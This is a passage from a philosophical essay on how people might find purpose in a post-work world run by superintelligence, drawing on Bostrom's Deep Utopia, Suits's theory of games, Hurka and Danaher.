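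Retired people come nearest to the mild future, because they have an income, friends who have also stopped working, and no stigma. Some people retire because they are ill or already unhappy, so simple comparisons that make retirement look bad for the sense of purpose are unreliable. *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life* (Ayse Yemiscigil, Nattavudh Powdthavee and Ashley Whillans, 2021) avoids this problem by using the ages at which Americans become eligible for a public pension, since reaching them encourages people to retire whatever their state of mind. Among 8,113 adults, retirement produced a sizable increase in the sense of purpose. The increase came mainly from poorer people leaving jobs they disliked, as Chapman and Danaher would predict.

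Pensioners, however, have done their share of work and can feel they have earned their rest. They also live among younger people who have jobs and may welcome a grandmother's help with childcare after school. Most importantly, many pensioners had some choice about when to stop working, and choice is the first factor on Gabriel's list. Superintelligence would end careers regardless of age, including those of people in their thirties.

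Most lottery winners keep working. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini et al., 2017) found that Swedish winners cut their yearly earnings by only about 1% of the prize, so somebody who won a million kronor earned roughly 10,000 less a year. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) surveyed players 5 to 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives, though the effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were smaller. Winners' decisions to keep working are limited evidence that people would choose to work even if they were rich, because many prizes are too small to retire on. Winners who quit also have free time while their friends are at work, a problem they wouldn't have in a world without jobs.

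In a trial run by OpenResearch, a nonprofit backed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024) report in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that those with the larger payments worked one to two hours a week less and spent more of that time on leisure than on anything else. Their stress and mental health improved in the first year, but the gains had faded by the second. The trial is a poor guide to life without jobs, because the payments were temporary and too small to live on, and most of the recipients' neighbours still went to work. But it counts against the hope that cash and a few spare hours will produce a leisure culture by themselves.

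On the whole, these studies support the optimists about life in a settled post-work society, but Scripter about the transition to it. Much of the damage of unemployment comes from poverty and shame, which a rich society without jobs could avoid. People who leave bad jobs on decent terms tend to do well, while those who lose work against their will, with nothing useful to replace it, do badly. O'Neill and colleagues think a basic income alone risks a "meaning vacuum", so they would use the gains from AI to guarantee people socially valuable jobs in fields such as education and environmental restoration. That could help for as long as the jobs need people. Once machines could do the work better, the jobs would exist mainly to benefit the workers, who would probably know this.

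### Useful to whom?

The optimists' case depends on the value judgement that being useful to particular people is enough, and that nobody has to be useful to the economy. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, whom Scripter quotes, has a good argument for the second part. If jobs were all that mattered, we should smoke more and get fatter, since illness creates work for doctors. Nobody believes that, so the economy's need for workers can't be valuable in itself. People value helping somebody, and a father who teaches his son to swim does that even though it isn't recorded in national accounts.

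But employment offers a kind of usefulness that family life seldom does. Tae Wan Kim and Alan Scheller-Wolf, whose work Scripter builds on, argue that paid jobs give people a way to contribute to society at large. An engineer at a waterworks serves a million people she will never meet. Her wage also shows that someone with no affection for her wanted what she could do, whereas the son at the swimming pool is not an impartial judge. Some people have no children and few friends. A shy man who repairs boilers may enter other people's kitchens only because of his job, and he would lose more than most if usefulness came only through personal ties.

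AI may also weaken personal ties. Spencer Greenberg, who hosts Clearer Thinking, told Bostrom about a friend who still preferred to discuss her problems with him rather than an AI, but who did not feel that way about all her friends. Bostrom agreed that if AIs became better companions, people would lose one way of being practically useful to each other. A superintelligence would presumably give better advice than any friend, without needing a brain implant. This could therefore happen under shallow redundancy, when people would still have to exercise to stay fit.

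In his conversation with Bi, Bostrom says that people value a connection to a particular person. If a robot took a parent's place and did everything better, the child would still lose the continuation of that relationship, even if nobody noticed the switch. This seems right, but it means the optimists are relying on people's attachment to each other rather than their need for each other's help. A woman who rings her father when a machine could give her better advice does so because she wants to talk to him. He matters to her as much as he ever did, though she hardly needs his advice.

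## Lives of experience and appreciation in a solved world

A man who no longer needs a job might take up swimming to keep his heart healthy, sleep better and have somewhere to go. In a plastic utopia, he could have the healthy heart and the sleep without swimming, and could change his feelings so that he no longer minded having nowhere to go, so even leisure would have no practical purpose. In his interview with Clearer Thinking, Bostrom compares people to insects, whose external skeletons hold their soft bodies in shape. Having to earn the rent and brush their teeth may give people's lives a similar structure, and without it they might become contented blobs.

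Positional goods would stay scarce, as the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel notes in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), but little else would give people a reason to exert themselves. Bostrom thinks that life could be very good all the same. He has what Cuthbertson reports as "five rings of defence" against futility:

1. Pleasure.
2. Rich experience, which gives the pleasure something to be about, such as a landscape or an idea.
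3. Activity that people do for its own sake, such as dancing.
4. Artificial purpose, a goal that people set up in order to have something to strive for, as golfers do.
5. Entanglement with other people and with traditions, which can give someone a reason to act that nobody made up to keep her busy.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reads the list as a series of answers to people with increasingly strict views about what counts as cheating. People who think feeling wonderful is enough need nothing on the list beyond pleasure.

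### Pleasure and what it is about

Bostrom thinks people dismiss pleasure too quickly because they picture an addict on a dirty mattress. Alexander imagines something more attractive: walking through the woods at sunrise while feeling the joy of a first child's birth, Einstein's excitement at glimpsing relativity and the ecstasy of a saint, all at once. The afternoon would bring another walk and a different mix of feelings. Technology could also supply a feeling of deep meaning, since some people already call a drug trip the most meaningful experience of their lives.

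Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that people who look down on such a life might change their minds after trying it. That would be weak evidence that the life is good, because a pleasure that strong might win them over by altering what they want, as heroin can. Pain provides a better argument. A migraine is bad mainly because of how it feels, and would still be bad on a day when the sufferer had nothing to do. If so, a feeling as good as a migraine is bad should have some value even if it leads to nothing else.

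Many people would still want the pleasure to be about something. Bostrom's examples are contemplating beauty, understanding truths and admiring goodness, and he points out that in some traditional ideas of heaven, people enjoy contemplating God in this way. People could also improve their powers of appreciation until they noticed as much in a poem as a great critic does, and then go on to enjoy art that no present-day human could understand.

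In *Visualizing Utopia*, Holden Karnofsky imagines a work of art in which the viewer lives through about fifty years of an invented person's life. The person marries at about 25, and the marriage has ups and downs for another 25 years before it slowly falls apart. Shortly after the divorce, the person wanders into a bar and hears a song that perfectly suits the moment, and the work ends there. People in this world call the whole work a "song" and judge it as one.

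People don't have to be needed to appreciate something. They already enjoy songs that would be just as good without them, and a woman who reads *On the Origin of Species* with delight doesn't mind that Darwin got there first. Carlsmith (2021) argues in *Actually possible* that the best experiences people now have are far from the limit, and that people can get some idea of what lies beyond them by extrapolating from their best moments.

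This part of Bostrom's case depends on the value judgement that people's experiences, and what they love in their lives, can make up for not being needed. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh these goods against not being needed, so readers can't tell whether they are enough to compensate. Ordinary cases help a little. A ninety-year-old widow may have nobody who depends on her, but love her garden, Schubert and her great-grandchildren. Most people would call hers a good life, though some would add that she must miss being needed. However, she brought up a family when it needed her, and nobody born into a plastic utopia would have that to look back on.

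A fair comparison between life today and life in a solved world has to include everything a solved world would get rid of, including ailments such as arthritis. Bostrom thinks that ending so much suffering might be reason enough to want such a world, even without any added pleasure.

### Whether life would become boring

People who had switched off the feeling of boredom might still lead boring lives, like a man who happily watches paint dry. Bostrom therefore asks whether there would always be something worth their interest, and he isn't sure.

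There may be only so many profound truths that a human mind can grasp. Bostrom, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, allows that Shakespeare might have nothing new to offer someone after a few decades of study. But he thinks that the 162,330th cup of tea, on a person's 200th birthday, may be as good as one she drank a century earlier. (That is a little over two cups a day from birth.)

A discovery changes the person who makes it, so she can't repeat it. Someone who follows Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime number can learn that fact only once, but she can enjoy tea every afternoon of a long life because her thirst returns.

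Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 10,000 profound discoveries to make and that each is worth 1,000 cups of tea. Together they are worth 10 million cups, however long she lives. At about 812 cups a year, she will have drunk that much tea after roughly 12,300 years. If she lives for a million years, she makes one discovery a century on average, and tea accounts for nearly 99% of the total value. With other numbers, tea would still eventually overtake the discoveries, as long as the discoveries are finite and the tea stays as good. An ordinary person might well tire of tea by then, but someone in a plastic utopia could have her taste for it restored.

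She could make the discoveries last longer. Bostrom suggested to Bi that people with very long lives might save some mysteries for later, because ignorance could become scarce. She could also enlarge her mind to understand harder truths. Or she could change her standards of interest a little whenever she ran out of art, so that finer differences began to matter to her. Those differences can be real, as when a professional tea taster learns to tell the teas from two hillsides apart. She would just be lowering her standards if she made herself fascinated by any blank wall.

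If she does run out, Bostrom thinks her life could be like a kaleidoscope, with fixed rules and endlessly changing patterns. He jokes that his lectures can't be as interesting to his students as the toy xylophone they got when they turned one. Babies learn faster, relative to what they already know, than anyone older, yet few adults think their lives have got worse since infancy. Bostrom thinks adults make up for the slower learning by thinking at a much higher level. People on a permanent plateau could say their own high level makes up for the lack of progress, but they couldn't look forward to a higher one, and anyone who values progress itself would miss that. In a 2024 review of *Deep Utopia*, Peter McCluskey writes that Bostrom's long discussion of interestingness convinced him that he was confused about which kind he valued.

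### Purposes that people cannot delegate

Enjoying tea won't satisfy people who want a purpose. A natural purpose is a reason to act that nobody created in order to supply a purpose. Bostrom gives a simple example of how such reasons could survive. A cares about B and wants her to have what she wants, and B wants A to do something himself. If a machine does it for him, B doesn't get what she wanted, so A still has a reason to do it.

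Alexander finds arrangements like this gimmicky, and describes one in which A pledges to be sad unless B climbs Everest. Whether the purpose is natural or artificial depends largely on why the other person wants the thing done. A father has a natural purpose if his daughter wants him at her piano recital because he is her father, but an artificial one if she asks him only out of kindness because he seems to have nothing to do. In a plastic utopia, she could also edit away her wish to have him there, so his purpose lasts only as long as she would rather risk disappointment than stop caring.

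People delegated a good deal of religion long before there were robots. Medieval Christians left money for priests to say masses for their souls, and some paid others to go on pilgrimage for them. Tibetan Buddhists have prayer wheels that a stream can turn. Religious rituals may therefore be less safe from machines than Alexander suggests in saying that people can't build robots to go to church for them at Easter or fast for them on Yom Kippur. Fasting is harder to delegate because a particular person has to go without food, but someone who had switched off her hunger would find it very easy, and her rabbi might think less of her fast.

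Some rituals even make people necessary to one another. Orthodox Jews need ten men for certain communal prayers, so a group of nine needs one more. Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi, who died in 1718, considered whether a golem, an artificial man, could count as one of the ten, and decided that it could not.

Honouring ancestors also can't be delegated. If a grandmother hoped that her descendants would remember her, a machine's complete record of her life doesn't fulfil that hope unless they sometimes think of her. But remembering her may take only an afternoon a year. And if medicine ended death, nobody would have new ancestors to mourn, and the existing ones would become more remote with every century.

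The wording of a promise determines whether someone else can carry it out. A man who promised to get his mother's roof mended can send a robot, but if he promised to visit her, he has to go himself unless she releases him. Ana, the receptionist who promised her late grandmother that she would learn German the slow way, has an unusually strong reason to do it, because her grandmother can no longer release her. Ana could have her sense of obligation removed, but if she then gave up German, she would still be breaking her promise, even if she no longer minded.

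Gifts are less secure. On Clearer Thinking, Greenberg gave Bostrom the example of a friend who has to speak at a wedding. An AI could write him an excellent speech, but the couple might be disappointed that he hadn't put thought into it. Bostrom thinks such cases are common, because what something expresses often depends on who made it, how and why. As long as the couple care about that, the friend can't delegate the speech. But customs change, and Bostrom wonders whether the preference for human company over AI company is just a hang-up of older people. A generation that grew up with AI companions might also not care whether a person wrote the speech.

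Most of these reasons seem slight next to feeding a family. Bostrom replies that they are "quiet values", which urgent needs now hide as the sun hides the stars. Once those needs are met, people could give more weight to upholding a tradition or to the beauty of how they live. This is somewhat plausible, since people often take more trouble over a birthday dinner when nobody in the family is ill. But if a wedding speech comes to matter more only because nothing else does, it's hard to say whether people have noticed a value they had overlooked or lowered their standards.

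Even with that extra weight, a purpose that nobody can delegate may take very little effort to fulfil. Visiting a grave takes almost none. Fasting is harder, and a strict religious rule can fill a whole day, as it does for monks. So people in a plastic utopia could have real purposes and still live easy lives, unless their traditions were demanding and they chose not to remove the difficulty.

### If everyone knew which religion was true

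Alexander doubts that religion could provide much purpose for long. People with far greater intelligence might work out which religion is true. If none is, religious purposes would lose their basis. If one is, he thinks its faith and mystery would vanish, and going to church would become a routine for avoiding punishment by a higher power, like doing taxes. He also asks how anyone could pray without unmet needs, or confess when technology could remove the inclination to sin.

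Worship could still be meaningful to people who were certain that God exists. Many believers already feel certain, and knowing that someone exists doesn't stop a person from enjoying their company. Prayer also includes praise, which Christians have traditionally expected the blessed in heaven to continue even though they lack nothing. Alexander's objection applies more strongly to requests and confession, though people could still repent of what they did before they had the technology.

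Proof that no religion is true would do more harm. Some atheists already fast on Yom Kippur out of loyalty to their families, and Alexander suggests that people who don't believe could honour their ancestors instead. But family loyalty is a weaker reason to fast than a command from God, and many believers would probably stop. Alexander wonders whether people who regretted learning the answer could have it erased from their memories, which might restore their faith.

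### Other cultures and other kinds of people

McCluskey thinks Bostrom focuses too much on the current values of people who debate AI and utopia, and quotes the complaint that Bostrom has in mind "leftist academics in rich Western societies". Someone from a society devoted to honour and conquest might find little appeal in a future of tea, art and family ritual. The objection is weaker against pleasure and beauty, which people almost everywhere have valued.

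McCluskey points out that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and he thinks Bostrom should have made more of this. McCluskey also expects his own feelings about having a purpose to change a great deal if he lives for millions of years. If the need to be needed is partly cultural, people who outgrow it won't require much compensation for losing their purpose, which weakens the worry that Bostrom is trying to answer.

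Ginevra Davis raises a more basic objection in Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*. She calls it a fantasy that humans with bodies and desires that evolved on the African savanna would rule a solved universe, because people who lived to see one would want to change. She argues that a plastic utopia would mostly be home to other kinds of beings, and wonders what world Bostrom is really writing about. Chapman expects people not to be very different, but only if they survive and remain human, a condition Davis denies would be met.

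Bostrom would not regard the change as a loss. *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008) argues that it could be good for human beings to become posthuman, and *Letter from Utopia* adds that the change could be as gradual as a baby's growth into an adult. The comparison eases the fear that people would have to die for their successors to appear. But it doesn't show that the successors' lives would be better, since people can also become selfish gradually, and it doesn't answer Davis's question about what such beings would do all day. They may have no interest in tea, and Ana's remote successor may no longer think of a promise about German as her own. Pleasure and appreciation in some form are the defences most likely to survive a change that large.

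### Why utopias sound dull

Even readers who accept all this may find a plastic utopia unappealing. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Karnofsky argues that the trouble lies mainly in describing utopias. He asked several hundred people to rate descriptions of utopias, and every description averaged below 4 out of 5. Individual features did much better, with "no one goes hungry" and "there is no violent conflict", for example, each scoring at least 4.5.

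Karnofsky thinks descriptions of utopia tend to sound dull, because they lack conflict, and homogeneous, because a specific description has to pick some way of life, which then seems compulsory for everyone. They also tend to sound alien, because the reader meets all the changes at once. He suggests that people a thousand years ago might have been horrified by a description of today's world, though it is probably much better than theirs. The utopia that scored best in his survey was vague, simply letting people live as they liked, but he finds utopias of that kind too hard to picture to be compelling.

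Bostrom's related explanation is that people's goals come from their present circumstances, so life in a world where none of those goals apply can seem like somebody else's. This may be why Alexander, after finishing *Deep Utopia*, wasn't sure he could write a story set in Bostrom's utopia with characters whose lives would strike readers as happy and meaningful. He considers this a fair test of Bostrom's vision. If Karnofsky is right, the test is harsh, because a story needs much more trouble than a life does.

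Karnofsky's argument works better for the complaints that utopias sound homogeneous and alien than for the complaint that they sound dull. A world that sounds homogeneous can contain a million ways of life, and one that sounds alien can feel like home to people who grew up there. But Karnofsky himself says that people get satisfaction from overcoming challenges and make friends partly by facing trouble together. If a plastic utopia removed all trouble, its inhabitants might really be missing something, and the fault would lie in the world, not in its description. They would have to make up for the loss with pleasure or put some difficulty back.

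Karnofsky describes an arrangement of possible worlds that he finds fairly satisfying, though no single world in it satisfies him. Each person starts in a waiting room with four doors. These lead to today's world without its most obvious evils, a world of constant pleasure, and two worlds in between. People can also design other worlds. Before entering a world, they decide how they will reconsider their choice. For instance, they might choose to forget the waiting room and return to it after ten years. Someone who left the world of constant pleasure with their old tastes intact would be a much better judge of it than someone who had never entered it or was still inside.

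## Games and deliberately chosen difficulty

People already take on difficulty they could avoid. Hundreds climb Everest on foot each year, though a helicopter landed on the summit in 2005. Astral Codex Ten remarks that everyone knows flying up is cheating. People could presumably go on choosing difficulty in a plastic utopia, where they could avoid nearly all of it. Bostrom calls this artificial purpose and lists it as the fourth of his defences against futility. The philosopher Bernard Suits had already gone much further in *The Grasshopper* (1978), arguing that people in a world without need would spend their lives playing games, and that this is the best life there is.

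### What makes a climb a game

Suits's hero is the grasshopper in Aesop's fable, who played all summer while the ant worked. Suits defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In his half of Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good* (2006), the philosopher Thomas Hurka breaks the definition into its parts, using mountaineering as one of his examples.

A player needs a goal that makes sense apart from the game. A climber's goal is to stand on top of the mountain. She also needs rules that forbid the easiest ways of getting there, such as taking a helicopter, though she can look for the best route within the rules. And she has to accept the rules because they make the activity possible. If she flew, she wouldn't be climbing. A technician isn't playing a game if he walks up to mend a weather station near the summit only because the helicopter has broken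 down, even if he takes exactly the same steps as the climber.

Suits makes the point about attitude in a comic exchange, part of which appears in Broadview Press's *Philosophizing About Games*. A man going to a concert at a place called C can't see why he should avoid B on the way. A runner explains that he likes getting from A to C without going through B, and before Robinson does. The concertgoer says he doesn't, and asks why anyone should tell him to keep out of B. The runner replies that they must have thought he was in the race.

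The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein used "game" as his main example of a word that nobody could define. Suits's definition does leave out some things people call games, such as Ring a Ring o' Roses, where the children aren't trying to achieve anything. This hardly matters here, because the definition describes well what climbers and chess players do when they refuse a short cut.

### Why games would be left over

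Suits never lays out his case for a life of games as a numbered argument, but it goes roughly like this:

1. People work in order to have things, so the aim of work is a state in which nobody has to do it.
2. Suppose people reach that state. Machines that respond to thoughts supply every material want, psychology has cured every personal trouble, and people know everything there is to know.
3. Nobody then has to do one thing in order to get another, so people have reason to do only what they value for its own sake.
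4. They can still take up activities that have a goal, such as building a house. But a machine would build the house at once, so anyone who picks up a hammer has accepted an unnecessary obstacle and is playing a game.
5. Games are therefore what people would do once they were free to do anything, and a life of games is the ideal of existence.

The fourth step is the most original, and it implies that many jobs would survive as pastimes. One of Suits's characters takes up carpentry because it needs more skill than ordering a house by telepathy. Christopher Yorke (2019) notes in *Bernard Suits’ Utopia of Gameplay* that others could mend the kitchen sink or do scientific research.

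The last step doesn't follow. People could spend an afternoon having tea with a friend, which isn't a game and has no goal that a machine could reach faster. Hurka also rejects the claim that games are the highest good, because he thinks many other states and activities are about as valuable. The fact that people turn to an activity when they have nothing else to do, as prisoners often turn to cards, doesn't show much about its worth.

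Suits called the life of games "the ideal of existence", but Yorke quotes a later essay in which Suits says that his utopia is not "ideally desirable", just logically inevitable. It is easier to defend the more modest conclusion that, in a world without need, most of the effort people put into reaching goals would go into games. The main exceptions would be things that nobody can delegate, such as a son visiting his mother who wants to see him.

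### What difficulty is worth

Hurka argues that games are more than a way to pass the time, because difficulty has value in itself. Building a successful business is an achievement, while tying a shoelace isn't for most people, and he thinks this is largely because building a business is harder.

His other argument starts from Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that stimulates the brain to give people any experience they like. Someone in the machine may think she is climbing Everest, but she isn't. Hurka thinks she lacks a connection to reality. The two such connections are knowledge, in which a person's beliefs fit the world, and achievement, in which she makes the world fit her aims.

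Hurka offers a rough way to count how much an achievement is worth. Each goal a person reaches counts for one unit, plus one more for each goal they reached as a means to it. Suppose a climber must get used to the altitude and stock her high camps to reach the summit, and each of these requires two smaller tasks. The four small tasks count for 1 each, the two larger ones for 3 each and the summit for 7, for a total of 17. Seven unconnected errands would total 7, and reaching the top as a helicopter passenger would count for 1. If a storm turns the climber back just below the summit, she loses the summit's 7 units and keeps the other 10.

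The sums are only illustrative, and Hurka admits that they leave out brute strength, which matters a lot in weightlifting and boxing. They also give complexity too much weight. A complicated tax return has many linked steps and demands precision, but few people think completing one enriches their lives.

Hurka's partial answer is that games offer a second good. He argues that if something is good, then loving it for what makes it good is a further good. A climber who turns down a helicopter ride because she wants the difficulty has both the difficulty and the love of it, while someone doing a hard tax return usually has only the difficulty.

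The case for a life of games assumes that difficulty people choose for its own sake counts as much as difficulty that circumstances impose on them. Hurka's account supports only part of this judgement. He compares freeing a nation from oppression with winning an equally difficult chess tournament. He thinks the liberator has done something more valuable, not only because it benefits other people but also because producing a good result makes the activity itself better. He therefore thinks people should admire Nelson Mandela more than Garry Kasparov. The inhabitants of Suits's utopia could follow every procedure a doctor now follows, but if pressing a button would cure the patient anyway, their medicine would lack the value of curing somebody who needed it.

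Chosen difficulty is worth having, but it is worth less than equal difficulty with a good result. Its one advantage over hardship is that people who choose a difficult activity are more likely to love doing it. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine does a great good by feeding his family, but if he spends the day wishing for the machine, he gets none of the value of loving what he does. Hurka thinks a world of games could still be better on balance than any world in which people have to struggle, because people who have to struggle lack things they need.

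Some philosophers think difficulty matters less in games than Hurka supposes. John Tasioulas, in the other half of *Games and the Good*, holds that the main good in games is play. C. Thi Nguyen emphasizes aesthetic experience, such as feeling the elegance of one's own moves. *Games and the Good Life* argues that Hurka's and Tasioulas's accounts are each partly right but too narrow. If much of the value of games comes from play or elegance, they could keep much of their value after superintelligence. A family can enjoy an easy game of charades even if a machine would be better at it.

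### Virtual worlds without headsets

Danaher thinks a life of games could be open to everybody, and he calls it a virtual utopia. In *Virtual Reality and the Meaning of Life*, he distinguishes two senses of "virtual". In the technological sense, a virtual world is a computer simulation. In the anthropocentric sense, it is anything that people create by imagining it and agreeing to treat it as real, such as money or marriage. He also describes the sports field and the stage as virtual arenas. A virtual utopia could therefore include activities that don't involve computers, such as mountaineering.

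In a podcast interview on the physicist Sean Carroll's website, Preposterous Universe, Danaher told Carroll that the more aware people are of having made up the rules they live by, the more virtual their lives are. At the extreme, they would see that everything they do is a game whose rules they control. Carroll objected that this stretches the word "virtual" too far to be useful, and Danaher conceded that it is a stretch. If marriage is virtual, then people have lived in virtual worlds for thousands of years. But in Danaher's utopia people could choose their games, whereas most people now have no choice about playing the game of work. According to a review of Danaher's book, the stakes would also be fairly low. People's dealings with each other would matter to them emotionally and morally, but nobody's survival would depend on the outcome.

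Danaher thinks that games, like other hobbies, could supply what people get from jobs besides money. He told Carroll that players even contribute something, since they add to each other's pleasure. Many jobs allow a larger contribution, as a nurse does more for her patients than a good opponent does for a tennis player. But a player can still be needed, for example by four people who have booked a five-a-side pitch and may well want a person rather than a robot as their fifth.

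William Hasselberger (2024), in *All Aboard for Virtual Utopia?*, objects that life in virtual worlds would cut people off from reality, much as Nozick's machine does. One of his examples is a simulated Everest that nobody can fall off. The objection is aimed at computer simulation and has little force against a club that climbs actual mountains. Danaher points out that people have real conversations and friendships in simulations, and that players who choose a simulation and can leave it are not deceived in the way that Nozick's examples suggest. Still, getting a figure to the top of a simulated Everest, which can be very hard, is a different achievement from climbing the actual mountain.

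Some people already prefer games to work. In a talk posted on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), Danaher describes Danny Izquierdo, a graduate in his early twenties who told a reporter that a few hours of gaming reliably brought a reward, which he couldn't say of a job. Danaher also cites research on young American men, who were working less and playing more while the percentage of happy people in their age group rose from the low to the high eighties. The trend may have other causes, and a few happy years of gaming are little evidence of what a lifetime of it would be like. At the time, Danaher said he didn't necessarily accept the case for a virtual life, because he liked to think he contributed something to the real world.

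### Games that nobody can imagine yet

Suits thought the old chores wouldn't save people in utopia from an "endless and endlessly boring summer". He urged people to start inventing better games now, as the ant stores food for winter, but he never described such a game, and Yorke argues that he couldn't have.

Yorke rules out some kinds of games in Suits's utopia. Suits stipulates that nobody there comes to harm, which excludes Russian roulette and probably boxing. Games of pure chance would soon bore people, as would noughts and crosses, which anyone can learn to play perfectly. Even chess might bore people who knew everything there was to know.

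Yorke also thinks a cultural gap keeps us from imagining the games people would play in a world without scarcity. Many present-day games are about beating an opponent, and the people who play them also compete for jobs and partners. People who had never gone short of anything might find such games brutish. Suits expected them to look back on today's game designers with "indulgent condescension". Yorke imagines prehistoric people trying to design games for us and coming up with Throw-a-Rock. He concludes that nobody has a good reason to accept that spending life playing unknown games in an unknown culture is the ideal of existence.

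Yorke's argument succeeds against Suits's claim that a life of playing games is the best possible. If someone can't describe what people do in such a life, we have no reason to believe him that it is the best. The argument is weaker against the modest view that games would be worth playing. A prehistoric rock thrower couldn't have designed the modern shot put, but she could have correctly guessed that people would still be throwing heavy things for fun. Yorke even allows that her game might be the ancestor of the modern one.

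People also already play games that can continue without new inventions. Children can play cops and robbers for as long as they like, since the point is to stay in character. Danaher gave a similar answer when Carroll asked whether people would run out of games. He accepted that they would if they lived forever, but bet that they wouldn't within an ordinary human lifespan, given how much people still find in chess.

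### When everyone knows who will win

Alexander accepts that people would still want sport but doubts that it would still work. His example, in Astral Codex Ten, is weightlifting.

How much a person can lift depends mostly on her biology and her training. If scientists understood both completely, a computer could use a sample of her genes to work out her ideal training programme and predict exactly how much she could lift after one or two years. Only a few people with extraordinary genes would have any chance of a medal, and they would compete to follow their programmes most exactly, so one of them could lose the gold because he missed a session to go to his mother's funeral.

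Perfect prediction would ruin this as a contest, but it wouldn't take away everything. A woman who learns that she could lift 120 kilos after two years of training still has to do the training. The effort stays the same, but the challenge shrinks because she can fail only by giving up. She might still value having done it, much as people value finishing a long course they knew they could pass.

Weightlifting is also about the easiest sport to predict. Alexander thinks football or baseball would be harder, because a computer can't foresee every gust of wind and might only be able to give one team a 78.6% chance of winning. Bookmakers already publish odds, and people still go to games. Prediction would probably do the least harm to games in which players respond to each other's decisions, which also best fit Hurka's account of difficulty. Players could also agree not to look at the forecasts,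 though there would always be someone tempted to look.

Redesigned bodies are a worse problem. Alexander argues that if athletes have robot bodies, whoever can afford the best one wins. Even if they only alter their genes, it becomes hard to say what an unfair advantage is. The same problem would arise on Everest, where a climber could ask for a body that ran to the top in half an hour, which would remove the difficulty of the climb without breaking the rule against helicopters.

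Suits's definition suggests a remedy, which is to extend the rules to the climber's body. Mountaineers have argued for a century about whether bottled oxygen counts as cheating, and they handle the dispute by giving separate honours to those who climb without it. Some sailing classes make every crew use the same design of boat. People in a plastic utopia could similarly hold races for unaltered bodies, or for bodies with a fixed lung capacity. Alexander replies that enforcing such rules might take a surveillance state. That seems right for prizes that people badly want, but it is much less of a worry for a woman climbing with three friends, since she would gain nothing by fooling them.

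A stronger player could also weaken herself. Yorke considers people who ask their machines for a limp to make football more interesting, or who have their knowledge of chess openings erased. He thinks this looks like self-harm, which Suits's utopia is supposed to exclude. But a limp that she chose and can end whenever she likes doesn't seem very harmful, though giving up an ability permanently would be more serious.

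### Who makes the stakes real

The climber may want her climb to matter to somebody else. According to Astral Codex Ten, Bostrom's solution is for A to pledge to be sad unless B climbs Everest. If A can't make himself sad by willpower, he can have his brain altered so that he will be. B then has somebody to save. A agrees because giving B a purpose gives him one too.

A's sadness would be real, and it would give B a good reason to climb. But A arranged to be sad so that B would have this reason. He is like a man who jumps into a river so that his friend can be a hero. The friend ought to pull him out, but may also want to reproach him afterwards.

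The pledge also creates a risk of misery. Without it, nobody would be sad whether or not B reached the top. If B has a 60% chance of success, the pledge creates a 40% chance that A ends up miserable, and success only puts A back where he started. The purpose itself therefore has to be worth more than that risk. It also has to remain worthwhile even though A could have a machine change his brain back in a moment. Unless A has somehow made the change irreversible, B's climb only saves him from having to ask.

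Alexander suggests the World Cup as a more natural version. Millions of fans will be unhappy if their team loses, but they didn't arrange this for the players' benefit. They care because they used to watch with their fathers, or because the whole street is watching. People don't mind that the rules of football were invented. Danaher told Carroll that players also discover things in a game that its inventors never planned, which is why football later restricted passes back to the goalkeeper. People still create these stakes, but no individual can call them off, which makes them much more like the stakes of ordinary life.

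Some games even have a natural purpose, one that nobody set up to give the player something to do. Suppose Ana, the receptionist, turns down the brain edit and learns German the slow way to keep a promise to her grandmother. By Suits's definition this probably counts as a game, because she accepts an unnecessary obstacle so that she can learn it the slow way. Having the promise as her motive doesn't change that, just as a professional golfer who cares only about the money is still playing golf.

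Another objection is that games leave nothing behind. Danaher concedes this for much of what happens in computer simulations, where a player can restore a dead character from a backup and replace stolen property at once. Suits thought people in his utopia could play bridge but not poker, because they would have nothing to lose. But players keep the skills they learn and the friends they make. People can also care intensely about a game without gaining anything from it. Hurka gives the example of Pete Rose, a baseball player famous for how badly he wanted to win. During the sixth game of the 1975 World Series, Rose said that win or lose, they were in the greatest game ever played. His team lost, and he said much the same afterwards.

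### Mountains without rescue

Falls on Everest have lasting consequences, and some climbers would say that the danger is part of the point. In a plastic utopia, a climber who fell into a crevasse could be back in bed a second later. Bostrom briefly mentions zones where such rescues would be unavailable. Alexander likes this idea more than anything else in the book, but asks what would happen if a climber dying in a crevasse shouted that she had changed her mind.

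A climber's commitment to go without rescue could be made binding in more than one way. The zone might contain no machines, so that nobody hears her call for help. Or a superintelligence might hear her and refuse, because she told it to before she set out. Both arrangements involve a choice to let climbers die there, although the first sounds kinder, because a superintelligence could have put a rescuer within reach and decided not to. Yudkowsky complains that people in the Culture, the machine-run society of Iain M. Banks's novels, live in the shadow of far greater minds. A climber might feel something similar about a danger that exists only because a superintelligence allows it.

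The argument for ignoring her plea is that she knew before she set out that she might beg, and still asked not to be rescued. If begging worked, nobody could take a real risk, and the people who wanted to would lose something they valued. The argument for saving her is that she is the one who is dying, and she may have learned in the crevasse how much she wants to live, which she couldn't have known at home. Doctors generally follow the later wish. In England, a patient who has refused a treatment in advance can withdraw the refusal as long as she can still decide for herself.

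Alexander wonders about a safe word that a climber could use to call for help. This would save lives, but a climber who can end the danger by saying a word is hardly in danger. Mountaineering today may be a better model. Climbers carry satellite phones and can call for helicopters, but people generally don't think this makes their climbs fake, because a helicopter may be hours away or unable to fly. A zone could copy this by answering every call after a delay of perhaps twelve hours, so that a climber could change her mind but might still die before help came. The delay would be artificial, though, and someone who could rescue her sooner would have to wait while she froze.

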